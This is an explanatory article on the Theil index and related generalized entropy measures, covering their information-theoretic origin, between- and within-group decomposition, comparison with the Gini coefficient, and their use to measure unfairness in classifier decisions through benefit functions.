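# The Theil index as a measure of inequality in model errors, benefits and segregation

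## What is the Theil index, and where does it come from?

The Theil index measures how unequally people share something, usually income. It works for any quantity that cannot be negative. The index equals zero when everyone has the same amount and rises as the amounts become more unequal. Henri Theil (1924–2000), a Dutch econometrician who worked in Rotterdam and later in Chicago, proposed it in his 1967 book *Economics and Information Theory*. Economists have used it ever since to compare incomes across countries, regions and years. Since 2018, computer scientists have also applied it to the errors and decisions of machine-learning models.

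The Theil index is still used for its original purpose, measuring income inequality. For example, *Semiparametric inference for inequality measures under nonignorable nonresponse using callback data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the index from household surveys when rich households are less likely to respond, and applies the method to income data from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey.

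Take n people with amounts x₁, x₂, … xₙ and a mean amount m. The index, which economists write as T, is

T = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/m) ln(xᵢ/m)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means a sum over all n people. In words: express each person's amount as a multiple of the mean, multiply that figure by its own logarithm, and average the results. Someone with nothing contributes zero, because r ln r shrinks to zero as r does.

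The Theil index measures inequality with a logarithm because it comes from information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty.

### Entropy and the random dollar

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs gave it its modern form in 1948, while working out how to encode messages in as few binary digits as possible. The economist Ravi Kanbur explains it with a chessboard in his lecture *Some New (Old) Directions in Entropy, Information and Measurement of Income Inequality* (2019). Somebody has hidden a prize on one of the 64 squares, all equally likely, and a machine truthfully answers yes/no questions. Going through the squares one by one could take dozens of questions. Asking whether the prize is in one half of the board, then whether it is in one half of the remaining squares, and so on, finds it in six. The entropy is therefore six, measured in yes/no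 questions.

When some outcomes are likelier than others, a good questioner asks about the likely ones early and needs fewer questions on average. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ the general formula is

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in yes/no questions. The Theil index conventionally uses natural logarithms, which give a unit equal to about 1.44 questions.

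Theil's step in 1967 was to treat income shares as probabilities. Suppose somebody draws one dollar at random from all the dollars that a population earns. If you earn 30% of the total, the chance that the dollar is yours is 0.3. How hard is it to trace the dollar to its owner? If one person has all the money it is no work at all, and if everyone has the same amount it is as hard as it can be. So the more unequal the incomes, the lower the entropy of the shares, and the shortfall from the maximum can serve as a measure of inequality:

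T = ln n − (entropy of the income shares)

This is the formula given earlier in another form. A person's share is sᵢ = xᵢ/(nm), so xᵢ/m = n·sᵢ. Substituting gives T = Σ sᵢ ln(n·sᵢ), which equals ln n + Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ because the shares add up to 1.

T is also a divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. Each person makes up 1/n of the population and, in an equal society, would receive 1/n of the income. T compares each person's actual share, sᵢ, with that equal share by summing sᵢ ln(sᵢ/(1/n)) over everyone. *The Young Person's Guide to the Theil Index* (Conceição and Ferreira, 2000) opens with Theil's description of the index as the information in a message that turns "the population shares as prior probabilities into the income shares as posterior probabilities".

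The U.S. Census Bureau's *Theil Index* page calls this a "distance" from a state in which everyone has the same income, and the quotation marks are deserved. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions. A divergence usually isn't. If one swaps the roles of the two sets of shares, the result is a different number, which Theil also proposed:

L = (1/n) Σ ln(m/xᵢ)

Economists call L the mean log deviation, or Theil's second index. In Kanbur's reading, T measures the surprise of someone who expected equality and found the actual incomes, whereas L measures the surprise of someone who expected the actual incomes and found equality. He thinks the choice between them should depend on which is the right starting point. He also notes that the mathematics doesn't require the benchmark to be equal shares, so anyone who thinks some unequal distribution would be fair can use it in place of 1/n.

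### Four people with 10, 20, 30 and 40

The mean of these four incomes is 25.

| Income | Multiple of the mean, x/m | (x/m) ln(x/m) | ln(m/x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.367 | 0.916 |
| 20 | 0.8 | −0.179 | 0.223 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 0.219 | −0.182 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 0.752 | −0.470 |
| Average | 1 | **T = 0.106** | **L = 0.122** |

People below the mean contribute negative amounts to T, and people above it contribute positive ones. A negative amount only makes sense as part of the sum, so it does not mean that a poor person reduces inequality.

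Calculating the index from entropy gives the same answer. The shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their entropy is 1.280, the maximum for four people is ln 4 = 1.386, and the difference is 0.106. Measured in yes/no questions, the entropy is 1.85, which is 0.15 below the maximum of 2. In practice, asking whether the dollar belongs to the person with 40, then the person with 30, then the person with 20 takes 1.9 questions on average. Entropy is a lower bound on that average, and one can get arbitrarily close to it by tracing many dollars at once and asking about them jointly.

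Four equal incomes give T = 0. If one person holds everything, that person has 4 times the mean income, the other three contribute nothing, and T = (1/4) × 4 × ln 4 = 1.386. L is then undefined, because its formula divides by each person's income and three incomes are zero. This limits L considerably outside the study of incomes, where many quantities are often exactly zero.

### Why zero means equality, and why the maximum is ln n

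T can never be negative because, for any positive number r, r ln r is at least r − 1, with equality only when r = 1. The inequality also holds at r = 0, where the left side is 0 and the right side is −1. If we set r = xᵢ/m for each person and average over everybody, the left side becomes T. The right side becomes the average of xᵢ/m, minus 1, which is zero because the amounts average to m. So T is at least zero, and it equals zero only if r = 1 for every person, which means that every amount equals the mean.

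The entropy form also gives the maximum of T. No share exceeds 1, so each term −sᵢ ln sᵢ is zero or positive, and the entropy of the shares cannot be negative. Since T is ln n minus that entropy, it is at most ln n, and it equals ln n only when one person has everything.

The maximum of T is ln n, so it depends on the number of people. Dividing T by ln n keeps the result between 0 and 1, but then one can no longer compare populations of different sizes. Suppose one person in a village of four has all the income, while in a country of four million, one million people share all the income equally. In both, a quarter of the population has all the income, and T is ln 4 = 1.386. After division by ln n, the village scores 1 and the country scores 0.09, about eleven times less, only because the country has more people. For populations of the same size, the division does no harm but adds no information.

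### The generalized entropy family

T and L belong to a larger family, the generalized entropy indices. Cowell (2003), in *Theil, inequality and the structure of income distribution*, showed that Theil's original idea leads naturally to a very general class of measures of this kind. The World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives the standard formula, with one parameter, a:

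GE(a) = [1/(a(a − 1))] × [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ/m)ᵃ − 1], for a other than 0 or 1

The formula would divide by zero at a = 0 and a = 1, but it has a limit at each, which gives GE(0) = L and GE(1) = T. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and GE(2) is half its square.

The parameter sets how much inequality at the bottom of the distribution counts relative to inequality at the top. Two transfers of income between neighbours in the worked example illustrate this. In one, the person with 40 gives 5 to the person with 30, so that both have 35. In the other, the person with 20 gives 5 to the person with 10, so that both have 15. The amount transferred and the initial gap are the same.

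| Index | Before | After the transfer at the top | After the transfer at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = GE(0) | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.092 |
| T = GE(1) | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| GE(2) | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

GE(2) falls by the same amount either way. T falls more than twice as much when the transfer takes place at the bottom, and L nearly six times as much. In general, a small transfer between two people whose incomes are about r times the mean changes GE(a) in proportion to r to the power a − 2. The index therefore gives extra weight to transfers among the poor when a is below 2, and to transfers among the rich when a is above 2. T is more sensitive to the top of the distribution than L is, but the common textbook description of T as sensitive to the top is misleading if it is taken to mean that T neglects the bottom.

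High values of a also have a practical drawback. In *How to Gauge Inequality and Fairness*, Tizpaz-Niari, Kosheleva and Kreinovich object that variance-based measures such as GE(2) give so much weight to a few billionaires that they reveal little about inequality among everyone else.

### Four properties

Economists favour this family partly because every member has four properties that most of them want from any measure of inequality.

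Anonymity means that only the amounts count. If the person with 10 and the person with 40 swap incomes, T stays at 0.106, so the index on its own doesn't show who is at the bottom.

The transfer principle, which goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, requires that inequality fall whenever a richer person gives some income to a poorer one, provided the gift is smaller than the gap between their incomes. The table above shows two cases. Some natural-looking measures violate this principle. For example, the sum of the absolute differences between each person's income share and an equal share is 0.4 for the original four incomes, and it doesn't change when the person with 40 gives 5 to the person with 30, because both were already above the mean.

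Scale invariance means that multiplying every amount by the same positive number leaves T unchanged, so counting in dollars or cents gives the same result. Adding the same amount to everyone does change T: if each of the four people gets 10 more, it halves from 0.106 to 0.053. This makes sense for income, where 10 extra units matter more to someone with 10 than to someone with 40. It is awkward for quantities whose zero point is set by convention, because the choice of zero point then affects how unequal the result looks.

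Population invariance means that copying the whole population leaves the index unchanged. For example, two people with 10, two with 20, two with 30 and two with 40 give 0.106, the same as one person with each amount. The index loses this property if it is divided by ln n.

Each measure in the family can also be split exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, and many users value this fifth advantage more than the other four.

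### Is the formula arbitrary?

The best-known criticism of the index is Amartya Sen's. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973, expanded edition 1997), he called T "an arbitrary formula" and said that an average of logarithms like this "is not a measure that is exactly overflowing with intuitive sense". He described the average as the logarithms of the reciprocals of income shares, weighted by income. Strictly, that is the entropy that Theil subtracts from ln n to get T, but the criticism also applies to T. In *The Informational Index of Income Inequality*, Dos Santos (2022) calls the concern widely shared and partly blames Theil, who justified his indices by the transfer principle and by the way they split into groups, but did not discuss what entropy might measure when applied to income.

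There are really two complaints here, and they need different answers.

There is a fairly strong mathematical reply to the charge that the formula is arbitrary. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues considered every index that averages some smooth function of r = xᵢ/m. They proved that the total can be computed from the size, mean and index of each subgroup only if the function is ln r, r ln r or a power of r. These are the functions behind L, T and the rest of the generalized entropy family. The draft paper *An axiomatic characterization of the Theil inequality ordering* reports that the economist James Foster had earlier singled out T itself, by adding a particular form of decomposition to the basic properties of an inequality measure. Requiring that inequality can be split by group therefore leaves little choice of formula. The arbitrary choice is now whether to require this, which is at least easier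 to argue about. The same draft holds that decomposability is "definitely not an essential property of an inequality index", and Kanbur agrees that its ethical importance, as distinct from its convenience, isn't obvious.

It is harder to explain the index intuitively, but Conceição and Ferreira tried to do so without information theory. They split 108 countries into a richer and a poorer half. In 1970 the richer half had 36% of the population and 82% of the income, and a sensible measure of inequality ought to summarise that mismatch. They built up to T from simpler formulas, including the plain difference between the two percentages. They conceded that the motivation for the logarithm was "somewhat arbitrary" at that stage, which is more or less Sen's point, and that its value shows only later, when one starts to split the total by group.

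Kanbur's random dollar works better because people can picture counting how many fewer questions it takes to find the owner. A later paper, *Shannon-Theil-Rawls* (Kanbur, 2024), connects the game to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Kanbur interprets T as a measure of how difficult it is to reach that position of ignorance. It is still fair to ask why anyone who cares about poverty should care how hard it is to trace a dollar.

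Kanbur and Snell (2017) give a more practical interpretation in *Inequality Indices as Tests of Fairness*. They imagine a helicopter that drops dollars on a population one at a time, and call the process fair if every person has the same chance of catching each dollar. Even a fair drop leaves some people with more than others. The likelihood ratio test, a standard statistical tool, measures how badly the hypothesis of equal chances fits the observed incomes, and Kanbur and Snell showed that the test statistic is 2 × (number of dollars dropped) × T. On this interpretation, a high T is evidence against equal chances. For the incomes 10, 20, 30 and 40, the statistic is 2 × 100 × 0.106, or about 21, far above the 7.8 at which statisticians would conventionally reject equal chances for four people.

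Kanbur and Snell point out that the test's result depends on the size of the unit. If the helicopter had dropped ten-dollar notes, ten drops would have produced the same incomes, the statistic would be about 2, and the test would not reject the null hypothesis. They therefore estimate the size of the unit from the data. Their test also assumes that incomes arise from something like a helicopter drop, which is a strong assumption for wages.

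Dos Santos raises a deeper objection to this reasoning. Entropy counts the ways individual items can produce a given overall pattern, and Theil's version treats dollars as the items and people as the places where they land. But dollars are interchangeable. If two people have one dollar each, swapping the dollars produces no new situation, yet Theil's entropy counts it as one. Physicists met the same problem in the 1920s with particles that nobody can tell apart. Dos Santos accepts T as a description of how unequal incomes are, but objects to using it to draw conclusions about the process that produced them. This also seems a reasonable answer to Sen's complaint, because the four properties are enough to justify T as a description, whether or not one finds the story about dollars convincing.

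### Some terms from machine learning

The index can also be applied to the decisions of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse" for loan applications. Developers build a classifier by training it on past cases for which somebody has recorded the correct answer, called the true label. Some true labels are wrong, because records contain mistakes.

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, and 60 of them would repay it. Repaying is the favourable label, so the base rate, the share of people whose true label is favourable, is 60%. A classifier approves 50 applicants, of whom 45 would repay and 5 would not. Those 5 are false positives, people who receive a favourable decision although their true label is unfavourable. Another 15 applicants are false negatives, people who would have repaid but were refused. The remaining 35 refusals are correct.

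A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that law or ethics forbids using as a reason to treat them worse. Base rates, false positive rates and false negative rates often differ between such groups.

The meaning of "positive" varies between fields. In medicine it normally means that the patient has the disease, so a false positive is an unfavourable result for a healthy person. Before comparing error rates across studies, one has to check which label each study treats as favourable.

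## How does the index separate inequality between groups from inequality within them?

Economists often ask how much of a country's inequality lies between its regions, races or age groups and how much lies within them. For any division of the population into groups, T is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The short proof relies on the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

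### The split, step by step

Suppose everyone belongs to exactly one group, and group j has nⱼ members with mean amount mⱼ. The group's share of the people is pⱼ = nⱼ/n, and its share of the total amount is sⱼ = nⱼmⱼ/(nm).

For a member of group j, the ratio to the overall mean is a product: xᵢ/m = (xᵢ/mⱼ) × (mⱼ/m). The first factor is the person's position in the group, and the second is the group's position in the population. Taking logarithms gives

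ln(xᵢ/m) = ln(xᵢ/mⱼ) + ln(mⱼ/m)

The person contributes (1/n)(xᵢ/m) ln(xᵢ/m) to T, so this contribution also splits into two parts, and we can sum each part over the group's members.

The logarithm ln(mⱼ/m) is the same for every member of group j, and the members' multipliers (1/n)(xᵢ/m) add up to sⱼ, so the terms containing this logarithm sum to sⱼ ln(mⱼ/m) for the group.

For the piece with ln(xᵢ/mⱼ), we can rewrite the multiplier as sⱼ × (1/nⱼ)(xᵢ/mⱼ). The group's total is then sⱼ times the average of (xᵢ/mⱼ) ln(xᵢ/mⱼ), and that average is the group's own Theil index, Tⱼ. Adding up all the groups gives

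T = Σ sⱼ ln(mⱼ/m) + Σ sⱼTⱼ

The between-group part is the sum of the sⱼ ln(mⱼ/m). It equals the value T would have if everyone received their group's mean amount, so it is never negative. The within-group part is the sum of the sⱼTⱼ, an average of the groups' own indices weighted by their shares of the total amount.

Take the incomes 10, 20, 30 and 40 again, with 10 and 20 in one group and 30 and 40 in the other. The overall mean is 25.

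| Group | Mean | Share of income, s | ln(mⱼ/m) | Between term | Own index, Tⱼ | Within term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 20} | 15 | 0.3 | −0.5108 | −0.1532 | 0.0566 | 0.0170 |
| {30, 40} | 35 | 0.7 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 | 0.0102 | 0.0072 |
| Sum | | 1 | | **0.082** | | **0.024** |

The poorer group's index, for example, is ½ × [(10/15) ln(10/15) + (20/15) ln(20/15)] = ½ × (−0.2703 + 0.3836) ≈ 0.057. The between-group and within-group parts add up to 0.106, the T of the whole population, and the between-group part is 77% of it.

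The example of the random dollar in Kanbur's chessboard lecture explains the weights. To find who has the dollar, one can first ask which group it belongs to and then who in that group has it. The dollar is in the richer group 70% of the time, so inequality within that group affects the search 70% of the time.

The split depends on how the values are grouped. If the groups are {10, 40} and {20, 30}, both have a mean of 25, so the between-group part is zero and the whole index of 0.106 comes from inequality within the groups.

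### Which indices split this way

Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, worked out every index whose total is a weighted sum of the groups' own values plus a term for the differences between group means, where the weights depend only on the groups' sizes and means. He assumed that the index is anonymous, population-invariant and smooth, and that it is zero only under equality. If the index is also scale-invariant, it must belong to the generalized entropy family, apart from a constant multiplier.

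The theorem depends on the requirement that the parts add up. Smoothness, scale invariance and population invariance are not enough without it, although *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018), which brought these indices to machine learning, cites the theorem as if they were. The square of T has all three properties but doesn't split additively. It can still be computed from the groups' sizes, means and squared indices, by taking square roots, combining them and squaring the result. *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) covers such cases. It shows that if the total can be computed in any way from the groups' sizes, means and index values, the index is an increasing function of one that splits additively.

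The weight of group j in the within-group part of GE(a) is pⱼ(mⱼ/m)ᵃ. This is the group's share of the people for L, where a = 0, and its share of the amount for T, where a = 1. For any other a, the weights don't add up to 1 unless the group means match. In the example, the weights for GE(2) are 0.18 and 0.98, which add up to 1.16. Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, required the within-group part to be a weighted average of the inequality inside groups, with weights that add up to 1. Of these measures, only T, which weights by income, and L, which weights by people, meet that stricter definition.

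### Why the Gini coefficient leaves a remainder

The Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of inequality, is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people, divided by n²m. For the four incomes it is 100/(16 × 25) = 0.25.

The Gini coefficient cannot be split as T can, and a small example proves it. If one group has values of 10, 20 and 30 and another is a single person with 20, the Gini of all four people is 60/320 = 0.1875. If the first group's values are instead 12, 16 and 32, its size, mean (20) and Gini (0.222) stay the same, but the Gini of all four people rises to 64/320 = 0.2. No formula that uses only the groups' sizes, means and Ginis can therefore produce both totals.

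The Gini index leaves a remainder when the groups' incomes overlap. When every member of one group is poorer than every member of the other, the gaps across groups depend only on the group means, and the Gini splits exactly. For {10, 20} and {30, 40}, it is 0.20 between groups and 0.05 within them, if we weight each group's Gini by the product of its population share and its income share. For {10, 30} and {20, 40}, the same calculation gives 0.10 between and 0.10 within, with a remainder of 0.05. This remainder arises because the member of the poorer group with 30 has more than the member of the richer group with 20. The economist Graham Pyatt described this three-part split in 1976, and economists have argued about the meaning of the third part ever since.

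In *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, Heikkuri and Schief (2026) split the Gini into within-group and between-group terms that add up to the total, and proved that no other split satisfies their axioms. Their between-group term reflects differences between the groups' whole distributions, whereas that of T or L depends only on the means. For example, if one group has the values 10 and 30 and the other has only 20, their formula gives 0.111 within and 0.111 between, although both groups have a mean of 20. A researcher may want either kind of between-group term, but the two aren't comparable.

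### Weighting by money or by people

Applied to the same two groups, L gives this:

| | Between | Within | Total | Between share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.106 | 77% |
| L, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.035 | 0.122 | 72% |

T gives less weight to inequality inside the poorer group because that group has less money. For many questions that seems the wrong way round, but if the group indices are averaged by population share instead, the within and between parts no longer add up to T. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the within part is 0.033, which leaves only 0.073 for the between part, when its actual value is 0.082.

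The error can be much larger than that. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, studied the smallest population in which the problem arises, a group of two people and a third person alone. The three income shares add up to 1, so every possible distribution is a point in a triangle, and Komarova mapped where in the triangle each measure goes wrong. In one example, the pair earn $0 and $46,500 and the third person earns $43,500, which is 87% more than the pair's average. T is 0.406. The pair's own index is ln 2, or 0.693. Weighting it by their two-thirds share of the population gives a within part of 0.462, which exceeds the total, so the between part is −0.056. The correct weight is the pair's 52% share of the income, which makes the between part +0.048.

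Population weights can make the between part move in the wrong direction, as well as give it the wrong sign. As Komarova moved income from the better-off member of the pair to the third person, the gap between the groups widened steadily, but the between part calculated with population weights fell before it rose. It was still negative when the third person earned about three and a half times the pair's average. These examples include somebody with no income, which is rare in household surveys, so real errors for incomes will usually be smaller. In general, the error is the sum of (pⱼ − sⱼ)Tⱼ over the groups. It makes the between part too small when the poorer groups are also the more unequal ones, and too large in the opposite case.

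The negative number does have a meaning, though, and it shows a limitation of T. Suppose a government closed the gap between the two groups by scaling everyone's income up or down until both group means were $30,000. The three incomes would become $0, $60,000 and $30,000, and T would rise from 0.406 to 0.462. T weights inequality within the pair by the pair's share of total income, and here the increase in that share raises T by more than closing the gap lowers it.

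So "how much inequality is due to group differences?" can mean two things. One can remove all inequality inside the groups and see how much remains, or remove the differences between group means and see how much disappears. For T in the four-person example, the answers are 0.082 and 0.073. For L, both are 0.087. The weights in L are population shares, and scaling a group's incomes doesn't change how many people are in it, so the within part stays exactly as it was. Every other member of the family has weights that depend on the group means. By Shorrocks's theorem, then, L is the only scale-invariant index with an additive split from which one can remove between-group inequality without disturbing the rest. (The Gini poses a similar dilemma: in *Inequality decomposition analysis, the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient*, a comparison of two ways to split it, one gives a clean between part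 and the other an unbiased within part.)

This is a good reason to prefer L for questions about groups. But L can't be used if any amount is zero, and T is then the usual choice. T's between-group part is still valid as the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's mean, but it isn't the amount by which T would fall if the groups had equal means.

### Finer groups always raise the between part

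Suppose we split some of the groups into smaller ones. The between part cannot fall, and the decomposition itself proves it.

Give everyone the mean of their new, smaller group. The T of this smoothed population is, by definition, the between part for the finer division. Now apply the split to the smoothed population, using the old, larger groups. Smoothing hasn't changed the mean of any old group, so the between part is the same as before. The within part is a weighted sum of Theil indices, none of which can be negative. Therefore

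finer between part = coarser between part + something that is zero or more

The extra term is zero only if all the new groups inside each old group have the same mean. The argument works for the whole family.

In the example, the between part is 0 when all four are in a single group. It rises to 0.082 when that group is divided into {10, 20} and {30, 40}, to 0.099 when 10 is then separated from 20, and to 0.106, the total, when 30 is also separated from 40. The proof applies only to subdividing existing groups, and a different grouping can have more groups but a smaller between part. For example, the three groups {10, 40}, {20} and {30} have a between part of just 0.010, compared with 0.082 for the two groups {10, 20} and {30, 40}.

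The between-group share of inequality is 0% by construction when everyone is in one group, and 100% when each person is a separate group. Divisions by sex, race or region create a few very large groups, which puts them near the low end of this scale. If 10,000 people were randomly assigned to two groups, the expected between-group share of GE(2) would be 1/9,999. Real groups differ by more than chance, but each still contains rich and poor people, and the variation among them counts as within-group inequality.

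Large groups also limit the maximum share. *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions* (Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, 2005) uses a lognormal income distribution, a common approximation to real incomes, with an L of 0.5. If one group contains 70% of the people and everyone else is a group of one, the between part can be at most 0.373 of this 0.5, however many groups there are.

Speicher and colleagues found the same pattern among 5,786 criminal defendants. They computed GE(2) for how favourably a classifier had treated each person, given whether the person went on to reoffend. At the classifier's most unequal setting the index was close to 0.6, while the between-group part for groups formed by sex and race never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group share grew when they combined sex, race and age into more and smaller groups. They concluded that fairness methods aimed only at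 gaps between groups may address a small fraction of the total unfairness. The arithmetic is correct, but the fraction would be small for almost any division into a handful of groups, and it does not measure how serious the gaps are.

In the 1970s, differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 15% of income inequality in Malaysia, so the economist Sudhir Anand recommended that the government concentrate on inequality within the groups. Kanbur objected that such calculations assist "the easy slide into a neglect of inter-group inequality", since average differences between groups can threaten social stability once they pass some threshold. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, between-group inequality may also deserve a much larger social weight than within-group inequality.

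A numerical example supports Kanbur. If two groups are the same size and one has twice the mean income of the other, the between-group part of L is only 0.059, even though the income gap is large. In South Africa around 2000, where L for consumption was 0.607, that would be less than 10% of the total. If the poorer group were a tenth of the population, the same two-to-one gap would give 0.018, or 3%.

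### Dividing by the largest value attainable

*Reinterpreting between-group inequality* (2007), by Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, proposes dividing the between part by the largest between part that the same incomes could produce with the same number and sizes of groups. The usual share divides it by total inequality, which the between part could equal only if everyone formed a separate group or if all members of each group had identical incomes.

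To find that maximum, one reassigns people to groups. Shorrocks and Wan (2004) showed in *Spatial Decomposition of Inequality* that the groups' incomes cannot overlap at the maximum, so one can line everyone up by income and cut the line into blocks that match the group sizes. In principle, one must try every order of the blocks. Elbers and colleagues prefer to keep the groups in their actual order of mean income, which takes a single calculation and avoids comparing a country with a hypothetical one where its poorest group is the richest. For example, if the poorest group makes up 50% of the population, the middle group 30% and the richest 20%, the poorest group is assigned the 50% of people with the lowest incomes, the middle group the next 30% and the richest group the top 20%.

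When the four incomes are split into two groups of two, the between-group part is largest, at 0.082, for {10, 20} and {30, 40}. For {10, 30} and {20, 40} it is 0.020, which is 19% of total inequality but 24% of that maximum.

With real data the correction can change the conclusion. Elbers and colleagues applied it, using L, to household consumption in eight countries. Differences between social groups accounted for 14% of inequality in Panama and 16% in Brazil, which makes the two countries look alike. As shares of the attainable maximum, the figures were 32% and 22%. About 90% of Panamanians belong to one group, Spanish speakers, so the between part there could never have been large. South Africa is the most striking case:

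| Division of South Africa's population | Groups | Share of total inequality | Share of attainable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and non-White | 2 | 27.1% | 79.6% |
| African and non-African | 2 | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| Four racial groups | 4 | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Race and language | 20 | 36.2% | 37.4% |

The usual between-group share is nearly the same whether one separates White people or African people from everyone else. The corrected figures differ sharply, because White households spent on average 2,210 rand per person a month against 407 for the rest, and the two groups' spending ranges barely overlapped. Dividing the groups more finely can also lower the corrected figure.

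The corrected share, however, measures only how completely the groups are separated by income, not how far apart they are. Elbers and colleagues illustrate the correction's purpose with a country where all serfs have the same low income and all landlords the same high one. Luck then spreads out the incomes in each class, but the richest serf remains poorer than the poorest landlord. The usual between share falls, although the serfs' prospects are no better, while the corrected share stays at 100%. But the corrected share would also stay at 100% if the landlords lost most of their advantage, as long as every landlord still had a higher income than every serf. In the four-person example, replacing 30 and 40 with 21 and 22 leaves the corrected share at 100%, while the between part itself drops from 0.082 to 0.016.

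The corrected share therefore measures how cleanly income sorts people into their groups. Elbers and colleagues present it as a complement to the usual share, and neither ratio replaces reporting the group means. They also considered testing whether chance alone could have produced the observed between-group part, but with household surveys the test nearly always rules out chance, so it doesn't help to rank one way of dividing people above another.

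## How are a model's decisions turned into benefits that the index can measure?

Anyone with a list of incomes can compute T directly, but a classifier produces approvals and refusals, some right and some wrong, which need numerical values first. Speicher and colleagues proposed first choosing a benefit function, a rule that gives each person a non-negative number for how good the decision is for them. This step requires most of the judgement. They then apply an inequality index to those numbers, as an economist would to incomes.

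### From yes-or-no conditions to a measure

Earlier research on fairness in machine learning mostly set conditions that a classifier either meets or fails, such as equal approval rates or equal false negative rates across groups. Speicher and colleagues asked which of two unfair classifiers is more unfair. Developers need this comparison because several studies had shown that no classifier can in general satisfy all the popular conditions at once, so they often have to pick the least unfair of several imperfect models. Developers also trade fairness against accuracy, and the proxies for fairness used in one training method don't carry over to models trained another way.

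They also criticised the best-known fairness condition for individuals, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It requires that people who are similar for the purposes of the task receive similar decisions. A classifier that releases every defendant before trial meets this condition, whatever the defendants go on to do. So does a classifier that releases exactly the wrong people, because reversing every decision of a fair classifier still gives similar people similar decisions. A benefit that depends on the true label avoids both problems, because both classifiers then give out unequal benefits as long as some defendants deserve release and others don't.

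Dwork's condition needs a measure of how similar any two people are, which is hard to agree on. Speicher and colleagues treat two people as alike if they have the same true label. That is much cruder, but it makes the index easy to compute from labels and predictions alone. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) emphasise this advantage in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*.

### Prediction minus label plus one

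If we write 1 for the favourable label or decision and 0 for the unfavourable one, the benefit that Speicher and colleagues use for individuals is

benefit = prediction − true label + 1

| | Deserves approval | Does not deserve approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1 | 2 (false positive) |
| Refused | 0 (false negative) | 1 |

Jin and colleagues use a bank's loan decisions as an example. A creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan will think the decision unfair. An applicant who gets a loan but will default receives more than they deserve, and other people will think that unfair. Everyone else gets what they deserve, which counts as a benefit of 1. The formula adds one because prediction minus label can be −1, and the index does not work with negative amounts. This also affects the result, because T changes when the same amount is added to everyone's benefit.

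This benefit function assumes that the true label is what the person deserves, an assumption Speicher and colleagues state explicitly. If a clerk has wrongly recorded that somebody defaulted, refusing that person a loan counts as a correct decision with a benefit of 1. The function also assumes that an undeserved approval is good for whoever gets it. That is plausible for a defendant whom a court releases by mistake, but less clear for a borrower who takes on a debt they can't repay.

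### Ten people and one classifier

Speicher and colleagues illustrate their proposal with ten people in three groups and a classifier they call C1.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | X | X | Y | Y | Y | Y | Z | Z | Z | Z |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1's prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
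| Benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The benefits add up to 10, so the mean is 1 and each person's multiple of the mean equals their benefit. The squares of the benefits add up to 14, which gives GE(2) = (14 − 10)/20 = 0.20. For T, the people with a benefit of 0 or 1 contribute nothing. Persons 5 and 6 contribute 2 ln 2 = 1.386 each, so T, the average over all ten people, is 0.277.

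The split by group works exactly as it does for incomes:

| Group | Mean benefit | Share of all benefit | Between term | Own index | Within term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.1116 | 0.3314 | 0.1657 |
| Z | 0.75 | 0.3 | −0.0863 | 0.2877 | 0.0863 |
| Sum | | 1 | **0.025** | | **0.252** |

The between-group part is 9% of the total. C1 gets three of group Y's four members wrong, but the group still has the highest mean benefit because two of those errors are undeserved approvals. A diagram in the paper mistakenly gives 2 to the false negatives and 0 to the false positives, the reverse of the formula, but this doesn't change any of the totals in this example. A second classifier in the same example has a GE(2) of 0.30, so it ranks as more unfair than C1.

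### Other benefit functions for other ideas of fairness

Speicher and colleagues matched each of the common fairness conditions with a benefit function, and the 0, 1, 2 scale is one of these functions. A dash in the table means that the calculation leaves out the people covered by that entry.

| What should be equal across groups | Correct approval | Correct refusal | False positive | False negative |
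|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False positive rate | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| False negative rate | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| *Individuals:* same label, same outcome | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

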